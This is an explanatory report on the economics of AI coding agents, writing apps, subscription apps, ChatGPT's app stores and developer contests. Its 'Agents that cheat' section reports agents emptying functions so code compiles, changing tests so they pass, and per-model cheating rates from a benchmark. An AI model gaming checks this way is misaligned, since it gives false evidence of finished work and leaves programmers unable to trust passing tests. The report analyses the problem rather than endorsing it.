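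Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The researchers estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. People seem to be giving the agent more valuable work, but a freelancer's price doesn't measure how much time the agent saved.

### Do the tools make programmers faster?

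The best-known controlled trial found the opposite. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

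Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains therefore deserve little weight.

The developers were unusually hard to help. After five years on a project, they already knew much that the model would have had to work out from the code, so they could write the change very well without it. A newcomer to the same project might have benefited from using the model. The models they used are also several generations old.

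METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Suppose half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save nothing. If the first half stays away, the trial measures no gain, although the true average is 20%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once.

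*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thought AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

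METR has since tried a design with no AI-free condition for participants to refuse. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This pilot used a single task, whose result can be checked by timing the script. It compares two models, so it can't show how either compares with working without AI.

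METR also examined Anthropic for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The speed estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

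The old trial is no longer good evidence that coding tools slow people down. Newer evidence suggests a real gain with current models, probably a large one on tasks that are easy to check, but no good trial has measured the gain in ordinary programming work.

### Maintenance and review

Faster coding shortens a project only in proportion to the time spent writing code. If writing code takes 30% of the time from idea to release and an agent makes it five times as fast, the total time falls by 24%. The other 70% of the original time goes on deciding what to build, testing and review, and agents can add to the review work. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites findings by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, that link AI use to more frequent delivery and greater instability.

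OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team of three engineers who built a new product entirely through Codex. In five months they merged about 1,500 pull requests, producing around a million lines of code. This is evidence that agents can do more than copy an existing program. But at 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, reading every line at 400 lines an hour would take each engineer almost six hours a day.

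Agents working on Bun produced changes faster than people could accept them. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on 9 July 2026 and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later found more than 5,000 open on the whole project and listed several release dates that its developers had missed. Many of these pull requests may be good fixes awaiting a decision, so their number doesn't measure defects. The stable version, released on 20 August, fixed more than 2,900 issues and added many features (Bun, 2026), so the Rust port alone doesn't explain the delay.

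### Agents that cheat

An agent cheats when it gets a passing result without doing the work, as when agents emptied Bun's functions to make them compile. The security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Such scenarios usually give an agent an opportunity to cheat, so the rates in daily work are probably lower, but the differences between models are large enough to matter to buyers.

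Cheating does more damage than ordinary mistakes because it weakens the tests. Suppose an agent writes code to fit the tests, or changes the tests, so that they catch only half of the faulty changes instead of 95%. By the earlier formula, the faulty share of accepted work then rises from 2% to 18%, while the programmer still sees every test pass. Before merging the port, Sumner checked that Bun's tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

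## Writing and content generation: wide use, weak prices

Writing has no automatic check like a compiler, so a person has to read what a model writes. For most everyday writing this takes only seconds, which helps explain why so many people use models for it. But specialised writing apps struggle to charge much, because a general assistant writes about as well and most of their customers already have one.

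### Editing, drafting and publishing

People use models for writing in three main ways. They ask the model to improve text they already have. They ask for a routine document, such as a cover letter or a project update, that a few people will read once. Or they ask for something to publish, such as a blog post or a product description, that has to hold strangers' attention.

Editing is the most common writing task on ChatGPT. In mid-2025, writing made up about 40% of work-related messages, more than any other use, according to Chatterji and colleagues. About two thirds of these asked for changes to text the user had supplied, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. Across all messages, including personal ones, 10.6% asked for editing or criticism, 8% for an email or other personal communication written from a prompt, and 4.5% for a translation.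 Users can check an edited email quickly because they know what they meant to say.

In Anthropic's June 2026 data, 20% of work conversations produced a document or report, 7% an email draft, and 6% an analysis or summary. These routine tasks differ little from one profession to another. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* classified 61.5% of work messages as generic tasks that many occupations share, such as writing emails, and only 21.8% as typical of the user's own occupation. A writing app for a single profession therefore leaves out most of what its customers write.

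In the same Anthropic data, about 80% of the conversations that produced marketing copy or blog posts were for work, compared with 13% of those that produced creative writing. The personal creative writing was mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. People who write for pleasure may use a model every evening without earning anything from it, which limits what they will pay.

Users differ in how closely they direct a text. Although the requests were similar, the median chat that produced a blog post went through 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Anthropic also found that prompts for blog posts and emails were written at about the same reading level as the results, possibly because users had pasted in drafts or source material, so much of what looks like drafting may be closer to editing.

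### Why an imperfect draft is still useful

Small errors matter less in writing than in booking, where a single wrong digit in the date makes the result useless. There are hundreds of good ways to decline an invitation, and a draft with one clumsy sentence is still nearly finished.

OpenAI's GDPval calculation assumes that an expert either accepts an output or redoes the work, but a writer can often fix a draft instead. Suppose an email takes ten minutes to write by hand and a model's draft takes one minute to read. Four drafts in five are usable after two minutes of fixing, and the writer discards the rest and writes those emails by hand. The average time is 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.6 minutes, less than half the time it takes to write every email by hand, even though no draft was usable without changes.

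### What writing experiments have found

In the best-known experiment on writing, from 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. That half finished 37% faster and received 18% higher quality ratings, according to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026). The tasks suited the model well because they were self-contained and didn't depend on precise facts. Participants therefore had little to check, and many submitted ChatGPT's text unedited.

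Newer experiments have found smaller benefits. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), researchers rewarded participants for either originality or technical quality. In the first of two studies, writers with an AI assistant took 18.6 minutes on average, about 10% less than the 20.6 minutes taken by those without one. The researchers suggest that people who wanted a reward for good work relied less on the assistant, and that reading, judging and revising its output took time. The tasks and time limits differed from those in the 2023 experiment, so the rewards may not fully explain the smaller saving.

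*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested editing. Participants wrote a draft, discussed it with an AI and revised it. Quality rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, but every group had an AI, so part of the gain may have come simply from revising. The groups differed in how much the AI flattered them. Those with an objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with seven to nine in the other groups, but final quality did not differ significantly. If a more objective editor makes so little measurable difference, customers will find it hard to tell that one editing app is better than another.

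### Where a fluent draft is not enough

A wrong date reads as smoothly as a correct one, so a reader who skims won't catch it. Citations are harder to check, because each one has to exist and also support the sentence it follows. If a report has 20 citations and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 67%. Checking them at three minutes each takes an hour, which may be more time than generating the draft saved.

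In legal writing, a small error can be very expensive. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with a legal database could have found that error in minutes. A "may" in a contract where the parties agreed on "must" is harder to catch, since the sentence makes sense either way and the mistake may not matter until a dispute years later. A lawyer has to read every clause, so checking remains expensive however well the model writes.

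Text can be free of errors and still lack a distinctive voice. If ten companies ask the same model for a friendly post about running shoes, they will get ten competent posts that sound alike. This hardly matters in a project update, but a columnist or a brand needs to be recognisable. Samples of earlier writing help the model imitate a style, though someone still has to judge whether the result sounds like the writer.

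### Demand for freelance writers

Freelance markets give some evidence of what clients will still pay a person to write. Research cited in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for easily automated writing and coding work fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that the sharpest declines in writing and translation were in short-term jobs. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites a study in which top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations fared no better than the rest, and may have lost the most.

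Content writing's share of job posts on the freelance marketplace Upwork has continued to fall. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared Upwork posts with a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. Content writing accounted for 14.5% of the conversations but only 1.3% of the posts in the first half of 2026, down from 1.8% of posts a year earlier. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the number of content-writing posts had already fallen at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall.

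These figures are consistent with clients writing their own text in ChatGPT, but they don't prove it. The two datasets cover different people, and the researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a stake in how the public sees AI and freelancing. Heavy ChatGPT use coincided with a falling share of posts, or light use with a rising share, in only 43 of 63 categories of work. Some companies may also have stopped ordering blog posts because search engines were sending them fewer readers. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's survey of Claude users, in which 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy, though that figure covers all services, not just writing.

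### Why the price of text falls

A 1,000-word article (about 1,330 tokens) written from a 500-token instruction costs 1.4 cents to generate on GPT-6.2 Sol and less than a tenth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna. If the user asks for 12 complete rewrites, to match the 13 rounds of a typical blog chat, and the application resends the whole conversation each time, the total on Sol is about 41 cents. The user's own time would cost $26, at two minutes a round and $1 a minute.

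Any developer can buy the same text at the same price, so an app that charges much more than its tokens cost is likely to attract a cheaper rival. As with the meeting summariser, the customer's next-best alternative limits the price.

Suppose a writing app's templates save a marketer five minutes a week compared with using ChatGPT, and that time is worth about $22 a month. If the marketer could cancel a $20 ChatGPT subscription after buying the app, the developer could charge up to $42 a month, ignoring switching costs. But the marketer probably wants ChatGPT for other things too. If the marketer keeps the subscription, one more article from ChatGPT costs nothing extra, so the developer can charge at most $22.

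If a marketer uses a writing app for twice as many articles, its templates save more time, but the developer can still charge only for that saving, not for the full value of the articles. The saving shrinks as general assistants need less instruction. Millions of people can therefore use models for writing every day while specialised writing apps earn very little from them.

### What happened to Jasper

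Jasper, one of the first copywriting apps, began selling before most people knew that a model could write text. Its founders tried OpenAI's GPT-3 in late 2020 and pitched a copywriting tool in an online seminar. According to Cromwell's *Hay Bales, Head Starts, and Hard Calls*, 44 people paid $1,000 each for the product before it existed. The app launched in January 2021 with templates for Facebook and Google ads. Contrary Research puts its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, at $42.5 million for 2021 and $80 million for 2022.

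Jasper had an advantage at the time because few people had access to GPT-3, and those who did had to work out how to instruct it. Asplund estimates in *AI writing goes enterprise* that Jasper and its rival Copy.ai kept about 60% of their revenue after paying for the model and other direct costs. Some of their first customers were freelancers who were not native English speakers and who resold the generated text at a markup on Upwork and Fiverr. Both the apps and the freelancers depended on clients being unable to get the same text themselves.

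In October 2022, Jasper raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Rogenmoser, 2022, *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round, Bringing Total Valuation to $1.5B*). OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks later. Asplund reports that customers replaced subscriptions of about $50 a month with ChatGPT, which was free or cost $20, and that revenue at Jasper and Copy.ai stopped growing or fell. Notion, Microsoft Word and Google Docs also added writing features, so people could get help in the programs they already wrote in.

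Mascarenhas (2023) reported in The Information that Jasper had cut its $140 million revenue forecast for 2023 by more than 30%. McKay reported in *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal Valuation as AI Growth Slows* that the company had also lowered its internal valuation by 20%, to about $1.2 billion, and replaced its chief executive. By February 2024, Jasper's customers had fallen from a peak of 120,000 to about 100,000, a smaller loss than one might expect given that a free product could write the same advertisements.

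Jasper survived by selling to the marketing departments of large companies. In October 2024 its new chief executive said it had more than 850 such customers and that revenue from them had doubled, without giving the amount (Young, 2024, *Ushering in Jasper's next phase of hypergrowth, powered by apps and workflows*). He described a campaign in which one marketing manager combined Jasper's customer records with data from companies' websites, produced 6,000 personalised emails in minutes, and sent them to the program that would distribute them. Nobody could have read them all in that time, since even 20 seconds each would take 33 hours. An awkward sales email does little harm, so the company could skip most of the checking that contracts would need.

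*Jasper AI Platform Delivers 342% ROI Per Forrester* (Blake, 2026) reports that Jasper's own engineers work inside customers' marketing teams. Jasper also sells an agent that monitors how brands appear in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Assistants like these took many of Jasper's first customers. Jasper's list price for a single user was $69 a month in November, according to *Jasper Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, the same as in February 2024. Tokens became far cheaper over that period, so customers who still pay $69 are probably paying for the tools around the text, such as stored brand rules.

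It is hard to tell how well the new strategy is working. In 2024, Young claimed that nearly 20% of the Fortune 500 were customers. MarketScale's *Jasper names a CMO and CFO as enterprise AI marketing shifts* gives the same share for August 2026. Jasper doesn't seem to have added many more of the largest US companies in almost two years, though it may be earning more from each one it has.

### Products with something besides text

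Hightouch, which also sells to marketing departments, started from its customers' data. Its software connects to a company's customer database and uses AI to write and run campaigns based on those records. NeuronFeed, a site that tracks startups, reports that Hightouch's annual recurring revenue grew by $70 million, to $100 million, in the 20 months after it launched its AI marketing product in late 2024.

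Suppose a pizza chain wants to win back customers who used to order every Friday. ChatGPT can write the email as well as Hightouch can, but it can't identify the recipients without access to the chain's customer records. Software connected to those records can choose the recipients, mention each person's usual order, and later check who ordered again. The chain pays for these functions, since the text costs almost nothing in either case.

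Hightouch had about $30 million in recurring revenue before it added the AI product, and the $70 million may include growth in its older business. Its success is therefore better evidence for adding a model to a product that companies already use than for building a new writing app around private data.

A small writing app can also improve on general chat tools. Sacra's *Startups Pivot to Enterprise Workflows* attributes the survival of Jenni, an app for academic writing, to citation and research features that those tools handled less well. If such an app links each citation to the passage it relies on, a check that took three minutes might take 30 seconds, and checking 20 citations would take ten minutes instead of an hour. Makers of general assistants can copy such a feature more easily than they can get access to a company's customer records.

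## How an application earns money, and how platforms absorb it

An app that people prefer to ChatGPT can still lose money, because the developer pays to attract each customer before earning much from them.

### The accounts of a subscription app

Suppose an app costs $10 a month. The app store takes a commission of $1.50 and the model costs $2.50, which leaves the developer $6. If 20% of customers leave each month, the average customer makes five payments (1 ÷ 0.2) and brings in $30. The general formula is:

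customer value = (price − commission − model cost) ÷ share of customers who leave each month

If advertising costs $40 per new customer, the developer loses $10 on each one, so faster growth increases the losses. If only 10% of customers leave each month, each one brings in $60, and the developer makes $20 after advertising. The developer breaks even if 15% leave each month.

| Change to the first example | Left each month | Customers who leave each month | Customer brings in | After $40 of advertising |
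|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | 20% | $30.00 | −$10.00 |
| Half as many customers leave | $6.00 | 10% | $60.00 | $20.00 |
| The store takes 30% | $4.50 | 20% | $22.50 | −$17.50 |
| The model's price falls by 80% | $8.00 | 20% | $40.00 | $0.00 |
| The developer charges $13 | $8.55 | 20% | $42.75 | $2.75 |

Cheaper tokens help this app much more than they helped the meeting summariser, because model fees make up a quarter of the app's price. But rivals get the same discount and can pass it on to their customers. Raising the price works only if very few customers leave because of it. At $13, the developer loses money again if more than about 21% of customers leave each month.

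Even the profitable version needs cash up front. Winning 1,000 customers at once, at $40 each, takes $40,000. Because 10% of customers leave each month, the developer recovers that money only with the eleventh monthly payment. The $20 profit per customer also has to cover all other costs, and a programmer's salary of $100,000 would use up the profit on 5,000 new customers.

### How long customers stay

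The best public data on these numbers come from RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026*, which covers more than 115,000 apps, mostly in 2025. RevenueCat sells subscription software to app developers and estimates that it handles about 20% of all subscription app revenue, according to PPC Land's *AI apps earn 41% more per user but churn 30% faster*. RevenueCat counts a monthly plan as retained after a year only if the customer has renewed it 12 times. The figures below are medians across apps.

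| | AI apps | Other apps |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads that lead to a payment within 35 days | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Monthly plans retained after a year | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Annual plans retained after a year | 21.1% | 30.7% |
| Payments refunded in the first billing period | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Revenue per paying customer in the first year | $30.16 | $21.37 |

If the same share of customers left every month, AI apps that keep 6.1% after a year would lose 20.8% a month, very close to the unprofitable example. Other apps would lose 17.8% a month, still too many to cover $40 of advertising. RevenueCat says AI apps lose customers 30% faster, which roughly describes the gap in annual retention, but on monthly plans the implied rate of loss is only about 17% higher.

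Across all types of app in North America and Western Europe, about 55% of monthly subscribers renew the first time, and those who do are more likely to renew again. If 55% renewed the first time and 82% each time after that, about 6% would remain after a year, as in the typical AI app. A customer would then bring in an average of $24, compared with $29 if the app lost a steady 20.8% of its customers each month. Improving the first month is therefore especially valuable to a developer.

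AI apps earn 41% more per paying customer than other apps, but they also have to pay for the model. If the store takes 15% of the revenue in the table and model costs take 25%, as in the $10 example, the AI app keeps $18.10 of its $30.16. After the same store fee, an app with no model costs keeps $18.16 of its $21.37, almost the same amount.

An app also spends money on users who never pay. At a conversion rate of 2.4%, it needs about 42 downloads for each paying customer, so spending $40 on advertising per paying customer works out to 96 cents per download. If each of the other 41 people uses ten cents' worth of the model before giving up, the cost per paying customer rises by about $4.

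Annual plans bring in money sooner, but they reward the developer when customers stop using the app. The median annual price in North America is about $40, or $34 after a 15% commission. A customer who uses the app all year costs the developer $30 in model fees, so the developer keeps $4, compared with $29 if the customer stops after two months. Selling credits avoids this problem by tying the price to use, and 12.5% of AI apps combine credits or similar one-off purchases with a subscription.

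RevenueCat counts any app whose main value comes from AI, including photo editors, so the medians describe language model apps only indirectly. It also leaves out apps below a minimum size, which probably makes the typical app look better than it is. However, among people who cancelled a monthly plan for a productivity app, a category with many AI apps, 36% resubscribed within a year.

Most new subscription apps of any kind earn very little. The median app made about $72 a month one year after launch, and only 4.6% reached $10,000 a month within two years. Developers released about 2,000 subscription apps in January 2022 and more than 14,700 in January 2026. With so many apps competing for attention, advertising is likely to become more expensive.

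### How a platform absorbs an app

A platform absorbs an app when it adds the app's main function to its own product. Model makers are well placed to do this. A small developer takes the risk of finding a use and shows that people will pay for it. The model maker can see which of its API customers are growing and check public app store rankings, then add the function to its general assistant, often at no extra charge.

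The maker also sets the price the developer pays for the model, decides who gets access to new models and chooses which apps appear in its directory. In the $10 example, a quarter of what each customer pays goes to a company that may become the developer's main competitor.

A platform can ruin an app by absorbing its function, even without taking all of its customers. If a free version in ChatGPT raises the share of customers who leave each month from 10% to 20%, the value of a customer falls from $60 to $30. The developer can no longer afford to advertise, even though the app is as good as before.

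OpenAI gave two examples at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. One was Space, a place inside ChatGPT for storing and editing files, with its own programs for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Shipper (2026) wrote *Vibe Check*, his review of the conference, in Space and called Space an easy replacement for Proof, his previous document editor. He liked it partly because he no longer had to switch between ChatGPT and another window. OpenAI's agents could also edit documents in Space faster than they could edit Google Docs through a browser.

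The other example was the Decisions API, OpenAI's competitor to Jev, the typed decision model that Šuppa and Kopčan tested. In Shipper's early trials, the API was faster and more accurate than Jev in a few tests but did worse in a broader set. It also accepted images, which Jev didn't. Shipper thought the API's effect on the market would depend on its price, which OpenAI had not yet announced.

Both examples show how quickly OpenAI can enter a market, but one reviewer's first impressions can't show how many customers Proof or Jev lost. Jasper is better evidence of the damage, since the company cut its revenue forecast by more than 30% after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI could have entered these markets without copying a particular company. A document editor, for instance, is an obvious addition to a program that writes documents.

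Smaller additions can have the same effect. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT has been able since August to start a task when an email or a Slack channel message arrives. It can also work on some websites that require a login. A startup that sells simple automations, or an agent that books tables on restaurants' own websites, now has to offer more.

One company can absorb only so much. In *There's an AI app store waiting to happen*, Miller (2026) argues that assistants can generate throwaway software, but lasting products need taste and long experimentation, and no laboratory has time to build them all. Miller sells such a product, so he has an interest in the argument. Apple came to a similar conclusion about the iPhone, which it launched in 2007 without an app store and opened to outside developers a year later.

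### The stores inside ChatGPT

OpenAI has tried several times to bring outside developers into ChatGPT. A store is one way to attract them, and contest prizes are another.

| Store | Opened | What developers could offer | How they could earn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins | March 2023 | A connection to an outside service | Through their own service |
| GPT Store | January 2024 | A version of ChatGPT with saved instructions, files and connections | Payments based on use, for a small group of US developers |
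| Apps | October 2025, with open submissions from December | An outside service with its own display in the chat | Links to their own checkout for physical goods |
| Plugin extensions | September 2026 | A panel beside the chat and an entry in the sidebar | Through their own service |

OpenAI offered plugins only to paying subscribers, who had to choose them in advance. It closed them in spring 2024, having already moved on to custom GPTs, which anyone with a paid account could make without programming. OpenAI said users had created more than three million by the time the GPT Store opened.

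Hardly anyone used most of these GPTs. In the *GPTZoo* dataset (2024), 414,720 GPTs had no chats, 262,473 had only ten, and just 24 had more than five million. The figures for popular GPTs look doubtful, because almost five times as many had between one and five million chats as had between 500,000 and one million, when one would expect fewer. But *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) found the same general pattern, with more than 80% of GPTs having fewer than 100 conversations.

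Daily use of GPTs was low as well. *Maybe Not Everything Needs an App Store*, by Siegler, quotes a 2024 report in The Information about a developer who analysed more than 36,000 of them. About 5% had 150 to 500 active users a day, and the vast majority had one or two at most. Siegler partly blamed the $20 subscription then required to use them. OpenAI dropped that requirement in May 2024, but he had predicted that this wouldn't help for long.

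In *GPTs updates. What can we expect in the future?*, a contributor to OpenAI's developer forum gives a more convincing explanation. People enjoyed making GPTs for themselves but rarely used other people's, and ordinary ChatGPT could do much of what a GPT did. Most GPTs were wrappers, and people who needed more could ask a model to write real software.

The store also gave developers little reason to keep making GPTs. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) found that people created fewer new GPTs after 19 January 2024, nine days after the store opened. The researchers suggest that the market was saturated or that developers saw no way to earn money, but didn't test either explanation. Some developers used their GPTs as advertisements. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) found that a substantial share of those who promoted GPTs on an outside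 directory were directing people to blogs or paid services elsewhere.

In October 2025 OpenAI tried again with apps from established companies, including Spotify and Booking.com. OpenAI promised in *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) that ChatGPT would suggest an app at the right moment. OpenAI also said that developers would be able to earn money from their apps, but MarTech's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT into an app platform* noted that the details were unclear. When submissions opened in December, apps could send customers to an outside website to buy physical goods, and OpenAI was still exploring other options, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

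By the end of March 2026, ChatGPT had more than 300 apps. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reports that app makers found the start sluggish. The apps were hard to find, and partner companies had deliberately limited what the apps could do. According to Hospitality.today's *ChatGBT app store struggles to gain traction* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, companies didn't want OpenAI to control payments and customer relationships, so most apps sent people elsewhere to complete a booking. Developers also complained of slow approval, bugs and a lack of data on how people used their apps.

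The September 2026 relaunch addressed some of these complaints. Developers can now build a full working panel beside the conversation, and ChatGPT recommends apps as people chat. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) had already described experiments with such suggestions. OpenAI also opened a Marketplace where large customers can spend part of their existing OpenAI commitments on software from more than 30 partners. But it announced no billing or revenue-sharing system like those of ordinary app stores, according to *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by TechCrunch and others.

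App suggestions in ChatGPT could help small developers whose apps people forget to use. When someone asks about dinner, ChatGPT can mention a recipe app they would otherwise have to remember. But OpenAI's software selects which recipe app to suggest, if any, and there is little reason to send the user elsewhere if ChatGPT can write the recipe itself. Suggestions are therefore more likely to help apps that do something ChatGPT can't, such as deliver the ingredients.

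It is too early to know whether the relaunch has worked. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports a potential audience of 1.2 billion weekly users for developers, but the GPT Store also had a huge potential audience. The 1.2 billion figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, whether or not they open an app.

Developers may eventually have to pay commissions to two stores. Under a policy introduced in November 2025, Apple takes 15% of purchases in mini apps inside larger apps, according to GMT8Press. If OpenAI also charged 15%, the developer in the $10 example would keep $4.50 a month instead of $6, the same as with a single 30% commission.

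### Which defences have held

Control over the final transaction has been the strongest defence so far. A hotel booking company has a payment system and contracts with hotels, so it can appear in ChatGPT and still require customers to book on its own site. The companies that limited their apps this way kept their customers but made the apps less useful. A small developer whose app only gives advice can't use this defence because the app handles no transaction.

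Integration with a customer's daily work also helps, but OpenAI is building the same connections. Its background agents, called Dots, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to 張. A product that only links email to a calendar is now easy to replace, but one that runs a company's whole approval process is harder to remove because staff would have to change how they work.

Private data has protected products such as Hightouch, but the protection depends on who controls the data. A pizza chain owns its customer records and can give ChatGPT access to them whenever it chooses. Hightouch would then have to compete on how well it uses the records. An app is safer if customers have built up years of history in it that they can't easily move, although that may deter customers from signing up.

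Trust mostly protects companies that already have it. Hospitality.today reports that many people are wary of giving an AI system their payment details, which favours a familiar booking site over a purchase inside ChatGPT. This wariness helps a new app much less, because people may trust an unknown developer even less than they trust OpenAI.

The evidence on regulation is weaker. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, sells through OpenAI's Marketplace, as do the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. OpenAI evidently finds it worthwhile to distribute specialised products in fields where mistakes are expensive, but the listings don't show whether regulation is the reason. OpenAI also sells an edition of ChatGPT for healthcare, which *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026) lists among the company's business plans. Legal requirements may keep out developers who can't afford to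 meet them, but OpenAI can afford lawyers and audits.

Woolf's account of falling prices suggests that being able to switch between models has held down costs. Apps are also becoming easier to move between platforms. ChatGPT's apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026). Claude also supports MCP, so a developer can offer much the same app in both.

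A new OpenAI programme makes it less attractive for developers to switch to another maker's model. About 15 partner products, including Notion, let ChatGPT subscribers use their existing allowance to pay for the model. If that removed the whole $2.50 model cost from the $10 example, a customer would bring in $42.50 even with 20% leaving each month, enough to cover the advertising. But a developer who switched would have to start paying for the model again. This is especially awkward for Notion, because OpenAI intends Space to replace products like it.

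Switching models also doesn't give a developer access to customers. Miller's company makes Penny, a memory notebook that works with both ChatGPT and Claude. He reports that OpenAI deleted the company's account when the company submitted a plugin, did so again after a second attempt, and never explained why. The company submitted Penny to Anthropic's directory on 26 August and had heard nothing by 10 October. This is one developer's version of events, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't share.

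## How a developer contest searches for uses

A platform can also attract outside developers by running a contest. The sponsor, often a company that sells a model or a development tool, may receive thousands of entries. The contest can succeed even if most of them are useless, as long as one is very good. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) contrasts this with a contest for salespeople. A sales manager would rather have 101 good salespeople than one star and 100 poor ones, but a research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ideas.

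A contest seems well suited to finding uses for language models, because thousands of people who know other kinds of work can suggest what a model could do.

### How good the best entry is likely to be

Suppose the quality of entries follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in which about two thirds of entries fall within one standard deviation of the average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the best of n entries should be above the average, in standard deviations:

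expected best ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The table uses this formula for the two largest contests and values from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* for the others. The last column rescales the results so that the average entry scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10.

| Entries | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 65.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1 |
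| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82.4 |
| 3,000 | 3.55 | 85.5 |

With ten entries, the winner scores 15 points above average. The next 90 entries raise the winning score by about ten points, and the next 900 raise it by only seven.

Scores may understate the value of a large contest, because a few apps earn far more than the rest. If each standard deviation of quality tripled an app's earnings, an app as good as the expected best of ten entries would earn about five times as much as an average one. An app as good as the expected best of 1,000 entries would earn 35 times as much as the average.

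But the formula assumes that entries are independent, and contestants often have the same idea. Google's 2024 contest received at least four travel-planning apps that used Gemini to write itineraries. If 1,000 entries contained only 20 different ideas, and the idea alone determined the quality, the best entry would be expected to score 1.87 standard deviations above average, the same as with 20 independent entries.

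A sponsor can get more variety by recruiting different people. Duhaime, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, studied a referral scheme at MIT's Climate CoLab, a website where anyone can propose ways to deal with climate change. Whoever invited the winner of the $10,000 grand prize would receive $1,000, whoever invited that person would receive $500, and so on up the chain.

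The scheme brought in 351 new members, of whom 16% wrote proposals, compared with 1.6% of other members. Among people who wrote proposals, 28% of the recruits and 19% of the others became finalists, though that gap could be due to chance. The recruits had joined through a link about a contest, so it isn't surprising that more of them wrote proposals. For an app contest, the more useful finding may be that people passed the link on to others far from the site's usual audience. A contest advertised only to developers mostly reaches people who program for work, and the industry has already found that use for language models.

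### Why each entrant does less in a large contest

More entrants mean a smaller chance of winning for each of them, and less reason to work hard. The standard model of this, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, treats effort like lottery tickets. Someone who contributes 1% of all the effort has a 1% chance of the prize. If V is now the prize and G₁ to Gₙ are the amounts that the n entrants spend, entrant i expects a profit of:

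V × Gᵢ ÷ (G₁ + … + Gₙ) − Gᵢ
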